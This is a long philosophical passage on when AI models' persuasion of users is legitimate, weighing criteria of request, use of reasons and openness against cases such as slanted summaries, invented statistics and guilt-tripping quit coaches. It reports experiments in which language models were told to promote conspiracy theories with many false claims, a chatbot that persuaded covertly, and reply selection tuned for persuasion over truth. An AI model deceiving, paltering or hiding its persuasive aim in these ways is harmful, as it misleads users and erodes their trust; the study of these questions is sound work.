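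Even so, Davis's view differs from the request criterion. People don't ask for most of the things they would like to know. A hiker on the wrong path may not ask a passing stranger to correct her, but she would be annoyed to learn later that he had noticed and said nothing. An unrequested influence can therefore be welcome, and a rule that treated every such influence as suspect would wrongly apply to helpful strangers. Requests and refusals are good evidence of what a person wants, but when she has given neither, the persuader has to guess. Persuaders guess badly, because someone who is sure of his arguments easily assumes that others would be glad to hear them, as Peter probably did with Claire.

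### Beliefs that people have a stake in

Marshall argues that political persuasion is prima facie disrespectful, meaning disrespectful unless something defeats the presumption. The argument relies on two psychological assumptions. The first is that many political beliefs have "commanding personal value", meaning that people maintain them largely because of what the beliefs do for them and only partly because of the evidence. In an example Marshall takes from the researcher Dan Kahan, an ordinary person's opinion about climate change has no effect on the climate, but she could lose most of her friends if she held the wrong one. The second assumption is that such beliefs are tied to "epistemic esteem", because the believer or the people around her take the belief as a sign that she reasons well. Marshall has spent years interpreting Kant, and he would mind being told that he didn't know what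 he was talking about much more in a conversation about Kant than in one about baking.

Someone who tries to change a belief of this kind can do one of three things about its personal value:

- Ignore it, which is insensitive. Marshall compares this to throwing out the cardamom that a cook was about to add to her soup, on the grounds that soup can be tasty without it.
- Mention it, which is uncivil. Few people would take it well if someone told them that they worry about climate change mainly to stay on good terms with their intellectual friends.
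- Work around it quietly, which is manipulative. The canvassers described earlier do this when they trade stories with voters. In about ten minutes they can shift opinions by several percentage points for several months, but they appear more open-minded than they are.

Marshall's evidence for the first assumption is more direct than his evidence for the second. For the first, he cites a large replication which found that social identity affects how people evaluate evidence. For the second, he relies on findings such as a survey in which American liberals and conservatives tended to see each other as more unintelligent than immoral. He knows of no study that directly measures how people react when someone dismisses their political views.

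The charge of insensitivity is also open to question. A cook cannot use cardamom that is in the bin, but a woman who hears an argument against her opinion can keep both the opinion and her friends. The comparison fits better when a persuader keeps pressing until the other person gives up the belief. Marshall's conclusion is modest enough to hold despite this objection. He thinks persuasion is sometimes obligatory, and that a persuader can often reduce the disrespect by aiming only to show that the other side has some merit. A more demanding approach is not to try to persuade at all. Marshall describes a blues musician who approached a Ku Klux Klan leader only to understand his views. They talked for years, and the leader eventually left the Klan.

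Marshall's argument applies very differently to the two test cases. Opinions about eating meat resemble political beliefs. A user may have learned to cook from her grandmother, eat with her family every Sunday and think of herself as kind to animals, and a good argument against eating meat threatens all of this. Almost nobody has a comparable stake in a plan for cleaning the bathroom. So even if the user hasn't refused to hear either, there is a presumption against offering the arguments about meat and hardly any against giving the warning.

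### When silence is disrespectful

Galley argues that withholding an unrequested reason can be disrespectful too, so an assistant that never offered one would avoid the objections above but could still be at fault. In his example, David, a professor on his way to lecture about vaccine misinformation, talks to Rebecca, a pregnant waitress who intends to refuse all vaccines for her child because she thinks the government has falsified the science. David has the evidence ready but says nothing, because he considers her incapable of weighing it. Galley calls this paternalistic, even though David has done nothing to her, because he puts his low opinion of her competence in place of her own opinion of it and manages her instead of reasoning with her. Galley thinks David ought to assume that she has made a mistake evidence could correct, such as trusting a bad source.

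Galley builds on a case from the philosopher Seana Shiffrin. A woman thinks a friend who wants help with his carpentry depends on other people too much. If she refuses for that reason without telling him, she is being paternalistic, because he never gets the chance to consider her reason and disagree. Telling him and persuading him to do the work himself is more respectful and is not paternalistic.

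The obligation Galley defends depends on motive and has many exceptions. David may stay silent because he is shy, because he doesn't know the evidence well enough, or because the diner is full of football fans and Rebecca is serving six tables. Even if the diner were empty, Galley says, David might owe it to her not to bring up vaccines where she works, but there would be no objection to his trying to persuade her if she came to his lecture. That concession considerably strengthens the case for the request criterion, since going to a lecture is a way of asking to hear the lecturer's reasons.

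Galley's view therefore gives little support to the assistant in Unwelcome Arguments. An assistant that drops the subject at the user's request respects her wishes about the conversation and implies nothing about her ability to reason. It would be different if the developer had told the assistant to avoid serious subjects with users who seemed slow. Galley also accepts that people have a duty to engage with others' attempts to persuade them, so the user may be at fault for refusing. But her duty would not entitle the assistant to enforce it. Marshall gives the example of a man who spends his weekends watching kitten videos. He may be failing in a duty to improve himself, but this gives nobody the right to interrupt him.

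### Comparing the warning with the unwelcome arguments

Unasked Warning and Unwelcome Arguments differ in at least four ways. The warning is about a danger, it bears on the user's own task, she has not refused it, and the assistant needs to give it only once. Varying these features one at a time gives some idea of how much each matters.

Suppose a user asks for a beef stew recipe, and the assistant adds a paragraph about how cattle die. This is steering, and many people would find it preachy, but she can skip the paragraph and her complaint is minor. The same paragraph is much worse if she has already said that she doesn't want to discuss eating meat. Davis's account explains the difference, because the user's refusal removes any doubt about her will.

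Repetition matters mostly because of what the user has already said. Giving one more argument after a refusal is rude, and giving ten more is harassment. Even a good warning can become objectionable when it is repeated. A user who has learned that mixing bleach and ammonia produces a toxic gas, and has replied that she will use soap instead, doesn't need the warning in every later answer.

Relevance to the request is a guide to what the user would want to hear. Someone who asks how to clean a bathroom wants to do it safely, so a warning about toxic fumes serves a purpose she already has. But a warning can be justified even when it is unrelated to the request. If a user who wants help with a job application mentions that she is heating her kitchen with a charcoal barbecue, the assistant should tell her about carbon monoxide immediately. Relevance also isn't enough to justify raising a subject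 the user has refused to discuss, such as the deaths of cattle when she wants help with a beef stew.

Danger sometimes justifies speaking despite a refusal. Suppose a user says "No safety lectures, please" and then describes mixing bleach with ammonia. One sentence about the toxic gas this produces still seems right, because she refused lectures without knowing about this danger, and her refusal doesn't clearly cover a warning about it. If she reads the warning and decides to go ahead, the case for arguing further is weaker, at least while she is the only person at risk. The case would be much stronger if there were children in the house.

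A committed vegetarian may reply that eating meat also puts others at risk, namely the animals, and this is the best defence of the persistent assistant. Marshall allows that preventing harm can outweigh the disrespect in persuasion, but thinks that potential harm is often not enough. The warning about bleach can prevent an injury within minutes, while an eleventh argument to someone who has stopped reading probably prevents nothing. This answer would be weaker if persistence did change what many people ate.

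In these variations, danger and refusal matter most. Tsai's conditions also support the warning, but for a different reason. The warning corrects a mistake about chemistry without suggesting that the user is generally incompetent, and it doesn't take away a decision she would have wanted to make without help.

### Arguing people out of conspiracy theories, and into them

In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published a large-scale test of unrequested persuasion, in which a chatbot later known as DebunkBot tried to talk people out of conspiracy theories. According to *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* (Wardle, Brown and Scales, 2026), each participant named a theory, rated their belief in it from 0 to 100 and explained their view. The model received these answers and one paragraph of instructions, which told it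 to "very effectively persuade" the person to stop believing the theory. The resulting conversations totaled about 1.4 million words, and surveys before and after showed that belief had fallen.

Wardle and colleagues analysed the transcripts and found that some participants had resisted the chatbot angrily, including one who called it "a pile of wires and electrical impulses". The researchers suggest that the conversations may have strengthened some people's beliefs, although the evidence that corrections backfire in this way is disputed.

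Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) later tested whether models could do the opposite. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, they ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans, who each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers randomly assigned a model to argue for or against the theory. The table gives the average change in belief, in points out of 100, and the share of the models' claims that were false when they argued for the theory. The instructions allowed the models to lie in every row except the third.

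| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

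A seventh model, GPT-5.2, usually ignored the instruction to promote the theory and argued against it, so belief fell by 14 points. This shows that developers can build a model that resists such instructions. The accuracy rule cut GPT-4o's power to promote conspiracy theories by about two-thirds, partly because the model sometimes ended up arguing against them. But even in the most accurate quarter of conversations without the rule, belief in the theory rose by about 11 points. Costello and colleagues attribute this to paltering, the use of true statements to mislead. Requiring every claim to be true would therefore not guarantee that the whole argument led people towards the truth.

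Participants were poor judges of which kind of conversation they were having. In the first experiment, they rated the arguments for conspiracy theories as slightly stronger than the arguments against them, and thought the model about equally unbiased whichever side it argued. Across all four experiments, counting only conversations in which the model followed its instructions, participants gave slightly better ratings to the model that argued against the theory. Corrections worked well. After a second conversation that rebutted the false claims, participants in the first experiment believed their theory 5.8 points less than at the start.

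It is less clear what the participants had agreed to. They had volunteered for a study and described a belief, but they had not asked anyone to change it. Those whom the model deceived learned of this only after the researchers had measured the effect, so they could not have knowingly accepted the deception at the time. Wardle and colleagues argue that researchers must not only obtain procedural consent but also make sure that participants leave a study no worse off. The corrections partly meet that standard. But the researchers assigned people at random, so both groups had agreed to the same thing. Their consent therefore cannot explain why it might be worse to argue people into a conspiracy theory than out of one.

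Members of the Reddit forum r/changemyview post their opinions and invite others to argue against them, which is a very clear request for persuasion. But that request did not extend to the AI chatbots that researchers used to answer members in one experiment, without permission and against the forum's rules.

Ordinary assistants are more likely to face the question in passing. A user who wants a film recommendation might mention doubts about the moon landing. A sentence or two of correction would be reasonable, and Galley would probably count it as a mark of respect. A full debunking would be more like Peter's evening with Claire, since conversations in the first three experiments contained 35 claims on average, and no one could weigh that many in a sitting. She would also have trouble telling whether the model was correcting or misleading her. She has some protection either way if the assistant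 stops when asked, because she can ask without first working out whether its arguments are sound.

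## Giving reasons and bypassing reason

The user in Unwelcome Arguments could at least weigh what she heard, but people who complain of manipulation usually mean that an influence bypassed their reason, changing their minds in a way that did not depend on their own assessment of reasons. If manipulation always does this, we can identify it with the use-of-reasons criterion without asking whether anyone requested the influence. It is not obvious, though, how much of a person's thinking an influence has to avoid before it counts as bypassing reason.

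### Three strengths of the criterion

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses several accounts of what it means for an influence to bypass reason. The strictest requires that the influence skip deliberation altogether. A looser one requires only that it escape the target's conscious attention. The loosest requires only that it add non-rational factors to the target's deliberation.

The standard example of bypassing deliberation is a subliminal advertisement that flashes "Drink Coke" too briefly for anyone to notice and sends the audience to the fridge, though real subliminal advertising probably doesn't work like this. *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (Gorin, 2014) uses an example from Alfred Mele, in which a dean hires psychologists to brainwash an academic called Beth into becoming more productive. Both are clear cases of manipulation, but a definition that requires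 bypassing deliberation entirely covers very little else. A smoker who is made to feel guilty still thinks about his daughter and his broken promises before deciding what to do. A user who is told that only someone of her intelligence would see the merits of a policy still thinks about the policy. Under this definition, neither the guilt trip nor the flattery is manipulation. An assistant that communicates only in sentences couldn't easily manipulate anyone either, since a sentence has little effect on a reader who doesn't think about it.

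The version about conscious attention turns manipulation into a kind of hidden influence, so its merits depend on how much openness matters.

Guilt and flattery count as manipulation if adding non-rational factors is enough. Joseph Raz had something like this in mind when he wrote that manipulation "perverts the way that person reaches decisions". But many innocent influences also add such factors. A photograph of a diseased lung on a cigarette packet may tell a smoker nothing new, and it works by making him feel something about what he already knows. A mother who asks her son how he would like it if his brother took his toys is appealing to the Golden Rule, but she wants him to imagine a feeling rather than follow an argument. Few people would call either manipulative.

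One could reply that emotions can be rational, so an appeal to a fitting emotion is an appeal to reason. The encyclopedia objects that we would then have to say which appeals to emotion are manipulative, which is nearly the question we started with. The objection is fair, but the reply still makes some progress, because we can often tell that a fear is out of proportion to the danger without first deciding whether anyone has been manipulative.

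### A candidate who quotes Scripture

Gorin argues against the view that manipulation must bypass or subvert a person's rational capacities, which are roughly the abilities to revise beliefs logically, to judge options by one's own values, and to act on the result. In his first case, Jones is running for US President and needs religious conservatives' votes. He quotes Scripture whenever he defends his policies, although he is very sceptical about God and the Bible. Some conservatives vote for him because they think he is like them.

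Gorin finds it plausible that Jones has manipulated these voters. Yet Jones has not bypassed their reasoning. His plan works only if they notice the quotations, infer that he shares their faith, and treat that as a reason to support him.

A defender of the bypassing view can answer that Jones subverts the voters' reasoning without bypassing it, since they would probably vote differently if they knew more about him. Gorin therefore looks for cases in which reasoning works as it should. In one, Jacques believes that life without God would be meaningless and not worth living. His cousin James, who stands to inherit his money, gives him the strongest arguments against God's existence, hoping that Jacques will kill himself, and Jacques does. James has not interfered with Jacques's thinking, and Jacques's conclusion follows from his beliefs. One might still say that Jacques had no good reason to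 die, and that James exploited a mistake about what makes life worth living.

To rule out that answer, Gorin describes a presidential candidate, Green, who cares only about global warming but cannot win on that issue. She asks polling experts which policies are popular, adopts them all, argues for them persuasively and wins. She then brings in climate policies that most of her voters oppose. Gorin stipulates that the popular policies are also the right ones, so people who vote for them do what they have good reason to do. He still thinks Green acts manipulatively, because she chooses her arguments only for their effect. He concludes that a person can manipulate someone using only good reasons and sound arguments.

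Green is a weaker example than Gorin suggests. Her voters would have wanted to know how much the climate mattered to her, so one could object to what she played down rather than to her arguments. Another of his cases avoids this problem. A man plans to tell a friend an outrageous lie in two months, and until then he gives her true information and sensible advice so that she will trust him. He then has to leave the country and never tells the lie. She would surely feel manipulated if she found the plan in his diary, even though every choice she made on his advice was a good one.

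All these cases involve a hidden purpose, so the concealment may be what makes them manipulative. Insincerity alone can't be enough. Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* describes a politician who wins an election with good arguments for protecting the environment, which she cares nothing about, and counts her as a manipulator. But a barrister may care nothing about the defendant, and an assistant that writes a case for rent control need not favour it. If arguing well for a cause one doesn't believe in were manipulation, Requested Brief would be manipulation too.

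### Four repaired definitions

Most philosophers who accept Gorin's criticism still think that manipulation is somehow hostile to reason. Four recent definitions try to say how.

Gorin's own 2018 proposal is that manipulation is influence that "deliberately fails to track reasons", whether or not the target's reasoning goes wrong. Jones, for example, would have quoted any book that his audience revered. In 2025, Massimo Renzo defined manipulation as intentionally interfering with someone's attempt to respond to her reasons for action, in order to make her fall short. She may fall short by failing to do what she has reason to do, or by doing it for the wrong reason.

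In the 2025 book *Manipulation*, Noggle defines manipulation as influence that works by introducing a mistake. The mistake may be a false belief, an emotion that doesn't suit the situation, or too much attention to something unimportant. Noggle also counts choices that people make against their own better judgement, so that the definition covers nagging and peer pressure, which need not involve the other three.

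Klenk thinks all such definitions are based on the wrong feature, because manipulators are often indifferent to their targets' reasoning and have no wish to damage it. On his account, an influencer avoids manipulation only if her method reveals reasons to the target and she would have chosen a different method if it had not. A teenager who sulks until his parents buy him a phone fails this condition, because he would sulk whether or not it helped them see why he needed one.

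Each definition suggests a question that someone could ask about a transcript of a conversation with an assistant.

| Definition | Question to ask of the transcript |
|---|---|
| Gorin: influence that deliberately fails to track reasons | Would the assistant have said much the same if the evidence had pointed the other way? |
| Renzo: intentional interference with the target's response to reasons | Was any passage meant to make the user respond less well to her own reasons, or act for the wrong one? |
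| Noggle: influence that works by introducing a mistake | Did the assistant succeed by producing a false belief, an unsuitable emotion, misplaced attention or a choice against her better judgement? |
| Klenk: influence by someone who does not care whether it reveals reasons | If a passage had not helped the user see her reasons, would the assistant have replaced it? |

Suppose a user is booking a weekend in Lisbon and the assistant writes, "Most people who skip the insurance regret it." Applying Noggle's test means checking whether the sentence is true and whether the worry it produces suits a cheap weekend away. Renzo's test requires some evidence of purpose, such as a deployer's instruction to sell insurance. One could apply Gorin's test by running the conversation again with a fully refundable booking and seeing whether the same sentence appears. Klenk's test requires comparing situations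 in which honest information would sell the insurance with situations in which it would not. Klenk suggests using causal models to study such counterfactuals. They are easier to study in assistants than in people, because researchers can rerun an assistant's conversation with one fact changed.

The tests also have weaknesses. The encyclopedia points out that there are many kinds of reasons, and that a definition of manipulation has to specify which kinds it interferes with. Jacques responded correctly to the reasons he thought he had, but perhaps not to the reasons he actually had. If an assistant persuades a gambler with a valid argument from his false beliefs about luck, Renzo's question has no clear answer until someone settles which kind of reasons counts.

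Noggle's treatment of pressure is also open to question. Klenk describes Taylor, who abhors drinking but joins in at a fraternity house because he needs the cheap room. Taylor may be judging sensibly that a few beers are better than losing his home, and if so, it is hard to see what mistake he is making. The Journal of Practical Ethics scheduled a debate on manipulation between Noggle and Shlomo Cohen for September 2026. Cohen doubts that any definition of manipulation will work and prefers to say that influences resemble the clearest cases to varying degrees.

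Klenk's own definition of manipulation is very broad. He accepts that under it, most parents of small children and many lovers are manipulators, and he says that whether this is wrong depends on the context. That is reasonable, but it means that an assistant that fails his test has not necessarily done anything objectionable.

### Leaving out the other side

The repaired definitions mostly concern what an influencer adds to someone's deliberation, whereas the page on rent control is one-sided because of what it omits. *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?* (Breakey, 2023) examines influence by omission. In its example, Anna, who is strongly pro-choice, is discussing abortion with Bob. She knows some facts about fetal development that would make Bob doubt her position, but she doesn't mention them because she thinks he would be wrong to doubt it. Everything she does say is accurate and relevant.

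Breakey calls this rational manipulation and defines it by five conditions:

1. A aims to persuade B of a thesis.
2. A believes that the thesis is true and rationally justified.
3. A knows some true information that B might take as important evidence against it.
4. A deliberately leaves this out, for fear that it would mislead B.
5. B has no compelling reason to expect the omission.

Breakey argues that it is usually wrong to persuade someone by leaving out relevant facts. If Anna does this to Bob, he has not agreed to let her select his evidence, and she could not ask him to agree without spoiling the effect. She also decides for him how much the missing facts matter, when he could have heard them and disagreed with her. His belief is fragile, because he may give it up, and stop trusting her, as soon as he comes across the facts elsewhere. Breakey excuses a speaker who runs out of time and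 covers only what she thinks most important. That excuse gets weaker as the conversation gets longer, and an assistant with a whole page to fill can't rely on it much.

Slanted Summary meets the third and fifth conditions, since the assistant knows of opposing evidence and the user asked for a neutral account. It may not meet the second, because the assistant may have no opinion about rent control. That hardly makes it better, since Anna was at least trying to keep Bob from what she thought was an error, and an assistant without an opinion would have no such purpose in hiding evidence. Breakey says that an argument can fail to meet one of his conditions and still be wrong.

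Requested Brief clearly fails the fifth condition. The user asked for one side, so she knows there is another and can look for it. Her case is therefore not rational manipulation, and Breakey's definition classifies the two cases differently even though their wording is identical.

It does so by considering what the reader expects. Without that condition, the brief fails Gorin's test for the use of reasons. If new evidence showed that rent control was a disaster, an assistant given the same request would still write the strongest case for it. With or without that evidence, the assistant doesn't choose its claims according to the balance of reasons. If this is enough to fail the use-of-reasons criterion, and hardly anyone objects to Requested Brief, then a request can excuse what the criterion rules out.

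Alternatively, one can apply the criterion to the reader's thinking rather than to the text. A debater who knows that she has one side's case can treat it that way and is no worse off for reading it. On this view, the brief passes and the summary fails. The request matters because it ensures that she knows what she is reading, which a heading such as "The case for rent control" would also have done. This seems the better way to apply the criterion, since the criterion is about how influence affects the target's assessment of reasons.

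This assumes that people can allow for a slant once they know about it. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) supports that assumption only in part. American participants who saw a short message implying that ChatGPT was biased against their party were persuaded less, but the model still had some effect on them. The researchers had told the model to stay truthful, so participants seem to have reacted to its reputation rather than to anything false in its arguments. A debater who reads the brief may likewise discount it too little, or in the wrong places. If so, some of its effect on her bypasses her assessment of the reasons, and only the fact that she asked for the brief can excuse that part.

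Requests are also less clear in practice than in the two test cases. Breakey notes that expectations conflict when one's best friend sells cars, because a friend should mention a car's faults and a salesman need not. A general assistant has a similar double role, since it writes advocacy for one user and gives advice to the next. Someone who types "Why is rent control a good idea?" might want the case for rent control or might want to know whether it is a good idea. Breakey's condition requires a compelling reason to expect omissions, and this question doesn't provide one. An assistant that presents only one side should say so, which takes a single sentence.

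### Guilt, flattery and made-up figures

Quit Coach's methods differ in how well they engage a smoker's reason. Fear of lung disease is a fitting response to the danger, and a smoker who feels it may appreciate his reasons better than one who can only recite the statistics. On Klenk's account, a picture or a display of emotion can reveal reasons just as an argument can. An appeal to guilt also engages reason if the guilt is proportionate to what the smoker did. A father who smokes in his child's bedroom has much more to feel guilty about than one who accepted a cigarette at a wedding.

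Flattery is harder to defend. If the coach tells the smoker that his willpower is extraordinary, and it isn't, it uses a false belief to change what he does. On Noggle's account, that is manipulation even if it helps him. On Renzo's definition, the coach might also be at fault if it got him to stop for the wrong reason, such as wanting to please it. A coach that tries fear, guilt and flattery in turn, keeping whichever works, fails Klenk's test even if it settles on fear.

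Gorin suggests one defence, using the example of a doctor who words a choice so that a severely depressed patient picks the option that fits her considered judgements. He thinks this is manipulation but not even pro tanto wrong, because the patient is not responding well to reasons at the time and the doctor aims at something she has good reason to do. A craving is usually milder than severe depression, so this defence only partly applies to the smoker, and the rest of the justification has to come from his request. Most people would let the coach flatter him a little because he asked it to, and here a request does seem to excuse something that the criterion rules out.

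The simpler versions of the criterion have trouble with Invented Statistics. The user thinks hard about the figures, so the assistant hasn't bypassed her deliberation. A percentage also looks like a reason, unlike a guilty feeling. The case is easy on Noggle's account, because the assistant succeeded by giving her false beliefs. The assistant also fails Gorin's and Renzo's tests if it made up the figures on purpose.

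But Gorin and Renzo both define manipulation as intentional, and language models often produce false figures without any apparent plan to deceive. Klenk's definition fits these cases better. He compares manipulation to bullshit in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's technical sense, which is speech without regard for the truth, so the speaker doesn't need to know that a figure is false. A model may not be able to care about anything, but we can still ask whether it would have given a different figure if the facts had been different.

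In *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, Klenk (2022) goes further by asking what makes someone a victim of manipulation. In Shakespeare's *Othello*, Iago tricks Othello into believing that his wife is unfaithful. Whatever is wrong with Othello's belief would still be wrong with it if Iago were a machine. Klenk proposes that behaviour is manipulated when an injustice explains it, whether or not the cause of the injustice had intentions. On this proposal, the user who changed her mind could be a victim of manipulation even if the assistant had no intentions in giving her its figures. But someone would first have to show that giving her those figures was an injustice, which is no easier than showing that it was manipulation.

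On any of these accounts, her request excuses nothing, because it never covered made-up figures, whereas the smoker's did cover flattery.

### Persuasion by weight of facts

Experiments on political persuasion suggest that real assistants often influence people through what looks like giving reasons. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science*, reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Each participant rated a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 language models, and rated it again. The statements covered 707 issues, and the conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared the changes in opinion with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

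The researchers randomly gave the models one of eight instructions. The basic instruction, to be as persuasive as possible, moved opinion by 8.3 points. The most effective, to provide facts and evidence, moved it by 10.6 points. Instructions to appeal to the participant's moral values, or to use the story-swapping method of the canvassers Marshall discusses, did worse than the basic one. Giving a model information about the participant added less than half a point on average.

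The number of factual claims seemed to matter most. The researchers counted 466,769 checkable claims, and each additional claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Differences in the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all conditions, and for 75% among models with their developers' own training.

Accuracy moved in the other direction. A model with access to web search rated 81% of all the claims more accurate than not, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. But when the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts, it made more than 25 claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10, and the accurate share fell from 78% to 62%. The same instruction lowered GPT-4.5's share from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. The researchers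 estimated that a chatbot with the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift opinion by 15.9 points, with nearly 30% of its claims inaccurate.

When the researchers told one model to make up information, its claims became slightly less accurate and it became no more persuasive, so false claims were apparently not what persuaded people. The falsehoods seem to have been a by-product of making so many claims. For conspiracy theories, however, Costello and colleagues found that the accuracy rule made GPT-4o much less persuasive. Perhaps facts are easy to find on either side of most political issues but much scarcer in support of a conspiracy.

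A transcript from these experiments can fail the repaired tests even though it would look like a good example of rational persuasion, with a great deal of evidence and little flattery. In some conditions, a second model predicted how much each of at least twelve possible replies would change the participant's mind, and the system sent the one with the highest score. The score did not measure whether a reply was true or helped anyone to see a reason. A system that chooses replies this way very nearly fits Klenk's definition of a manipulator. Among the open models that the researchers had trained for conversation, the procedure raised persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered the accurate share of claims by 2.2 percentage points. The loss of accuracy was small, but nothing in the procedure would have prevented a larger one.

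A good objection is that people who respond to evidence should change their minds more when they get more of it, so the link between the number of claims and persuasion may only show that participants were reasoning. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) lists several explanations that fit its data. Each claim might add a little weight, or a longer list might be more likely to include an argument that a given person finds convincing. People might also take the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. The first two explanations sound like reasoning and the third more like a shortcut, but the experiments don't show which is right.

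Accuracy mattered little in the 2026 experiments, which included 18,978 conversations. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, and the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Participants who read a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had made things up (a correlation of 0.05). Participants also felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones. They may well have reasoned carefully about what they read, but they could not check it, so whether it was true had little effect on the outcome.

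Speed may be part of the explanation. The models beat elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6 points. When the researchers limited a model to human message length and speed, it made about 12 claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than debaters who had practised against the AI. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that long, rapid messages may give people less chance to think of objections. If so, the influence would bypass some of their reasoning even when every claim was true.

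The follow-up results count somewhat against this. Opinions that people form without much thought tend to fade sooner, so the models' influence should have faded faster than the human persuaders'. Instead, five to ten months later, 1.9 of the models' original 12.9 points remained, while the effect of the human persuaders was too small to detect. But both effects had mostly worn off, and small remainders are weak evidence about how people were thinking at the time.

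Facts may not always be the most effective method. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found no overall advantage in telling models to use information. The instruction made Claude and Grok more persuasive, made GPT considerably less so and had mixed effects on Gemini, which suggests that the best method may depend on the model. Calls to action were correlated with larger changes of opinion, whereas explicit sources and numbers were not. The researchers did not assign these strategies at random, so the correlations may not be causal.

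Accuracy also varied widely between models in the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, with some more accurate on average than the human persuaders and others much less accurate. This affects even Requested Brief, the easiest of the eight cases. Every claim in it is true by stipulation, but a user who asks a real assistant for its strongest one-sided case has no guarantee that the claims will be true. She may get Invented Statistics instead and would probably not notice.

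## Openness about the aim

Several of Gorin's manipulators offer only good reasons, but all of them conceal a purpose. One of them gave his friend two months of sensible advice so that she would believe a later lie, and he could hardly have told her his plan. Under the openness criterion, this concealment is what matters.

### What can be hidden

People may not know that someone is influencing them. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) describe a chatbot they told to argue about universal basic income (a regular payment from the state to everyone), but only when the subject would not arouse suspicion. Someone asking about household budgets would have seen a passing remark about it.

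She may also know that someone wants to influence her but not how. *Are All Deceptions Manipulative or All Manipulations Deceptive?* (Cohen, 2023) gives the example of a drug company that makes its tranquillisers blue because people associate blue with calm. Customers know that the company wants to sell them pills, but not that the colour makes the pills seem stronger.

A user may also be wrong only about the purpose of what she reads. The user in Slanted Summary can read every word of the page and expects it to affect her opinion of rent control, but she thinks it is there to inform her.

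Openness about the aim concerns only the purpose of the influence. Requiring people to explain the mechanism as well would be excessive. Health authorities don't explain the psychology of disgust beside a photograph of a diseased lung, yet few smokers feel deceived. The philosophers Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum argue that smokers can guess roughly why the picture is there. If smokers learned that the alcohol industry had paid for the pictures to turn them into drinkers, they would rightly feel manipulated, even though the pictures would look and work the same.

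### Hidden influence and hidden intentions

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which the target isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. This definition explains well why manipulation threatens autonomy. A customer who knows that a salesman earns commission can allow for it when he praises the more expensive sofa. If she doesn't know, his interest in the sale affects her decision and she can't take it into account.

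Radim Belohrad and Gregory Whitfield hold that manipulators conceal their intentions. According to Belohrad, manipulators always project intentions that differ from their real ones, as Iago does when he poses as Othello's friend. Under Whitfield's definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, a manipulator tries to make someone want or do something other than what he thinks she wants, using methods that obscure his intentions and make them deniable. Whitfield's paper, *On the concept of political manipulation* (2022), deals mainly with politics, and one of its examples is a lobbying group that prints its leaflets to look like utility bills.

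Belohrad concludes that all manipulation is deception, because hiding an intention gives the target a false belief about it. Cohen replies that withholding information from someone is not the same as deceiving her. For example, a shopper who doesn't tell a stallholder why she wants a vase hasn't deceived anyone. Cohen quotes Thomas Carson's view that withholding information can amount to deception when a person is clearly expected to provide it, has promised to, or has a professional obligation to.

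Carson's condition fits Slanted Summary exactly. The user asked for a neutral summary, and the assistant answered as if it were giving one, which gave her every reason to expect the other side's evidence. A pamphlet left on a bus seat would not create that expectation, even if it contained the same words, and neither would the version of the page headed "The case for rent control".

### Manipulation in the open

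Other kinds of manipulation are open. A teenager who nags his parents for a phone makes his aim plain, and so do adolescents who press a friend to smoke. In one of Cohen's examples, a mother objects to her daughter's trivial decision, which is none of her business, and asks how she can do this after all the hardship of raising her. The daughter recognizes the manipulation at once but admits that it tends to work. Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, also holds that manipulation is sometimes overt.

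Belohrad answers that such cases are really coercion, since the target sees what is happening and still can't resist. Cohen finds this implausible. Drug companies often choose very attractive sales representatives, and doctors know why. The attention still influences what the doctors prescribe, but it would be absurd to call a pleasant conversation coercion. Openness also normally gives a target more control, so if an open guilt trip were coercive, a hidden one would be even more so.

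Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum also allow that someone who recognises a guilt trip, could resist it and gives in anyway has acted on a bad reason without being manipulated. This is partly a decision about how to use the word "manipulated". The daughter could accept that usage and still complain that her mother had no right to use her guilt in that way, and a criterion of legitimate influence has to account for that complaint whatever we call the tactic.

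Belohrad also asks whether a manipulator could be fully explicit about her intentions and still succeed. Cohen's best counterexample is the open-label placebo, a pill that the doctor tells the patient is a placebo. There is growing evidence that such pills work anyway. The example shows that an influence that doesn't work through reasons can still succeed when it is fully disclosed. It doesn't show that open manipulation is wrong, since patients presumably welcome the help.

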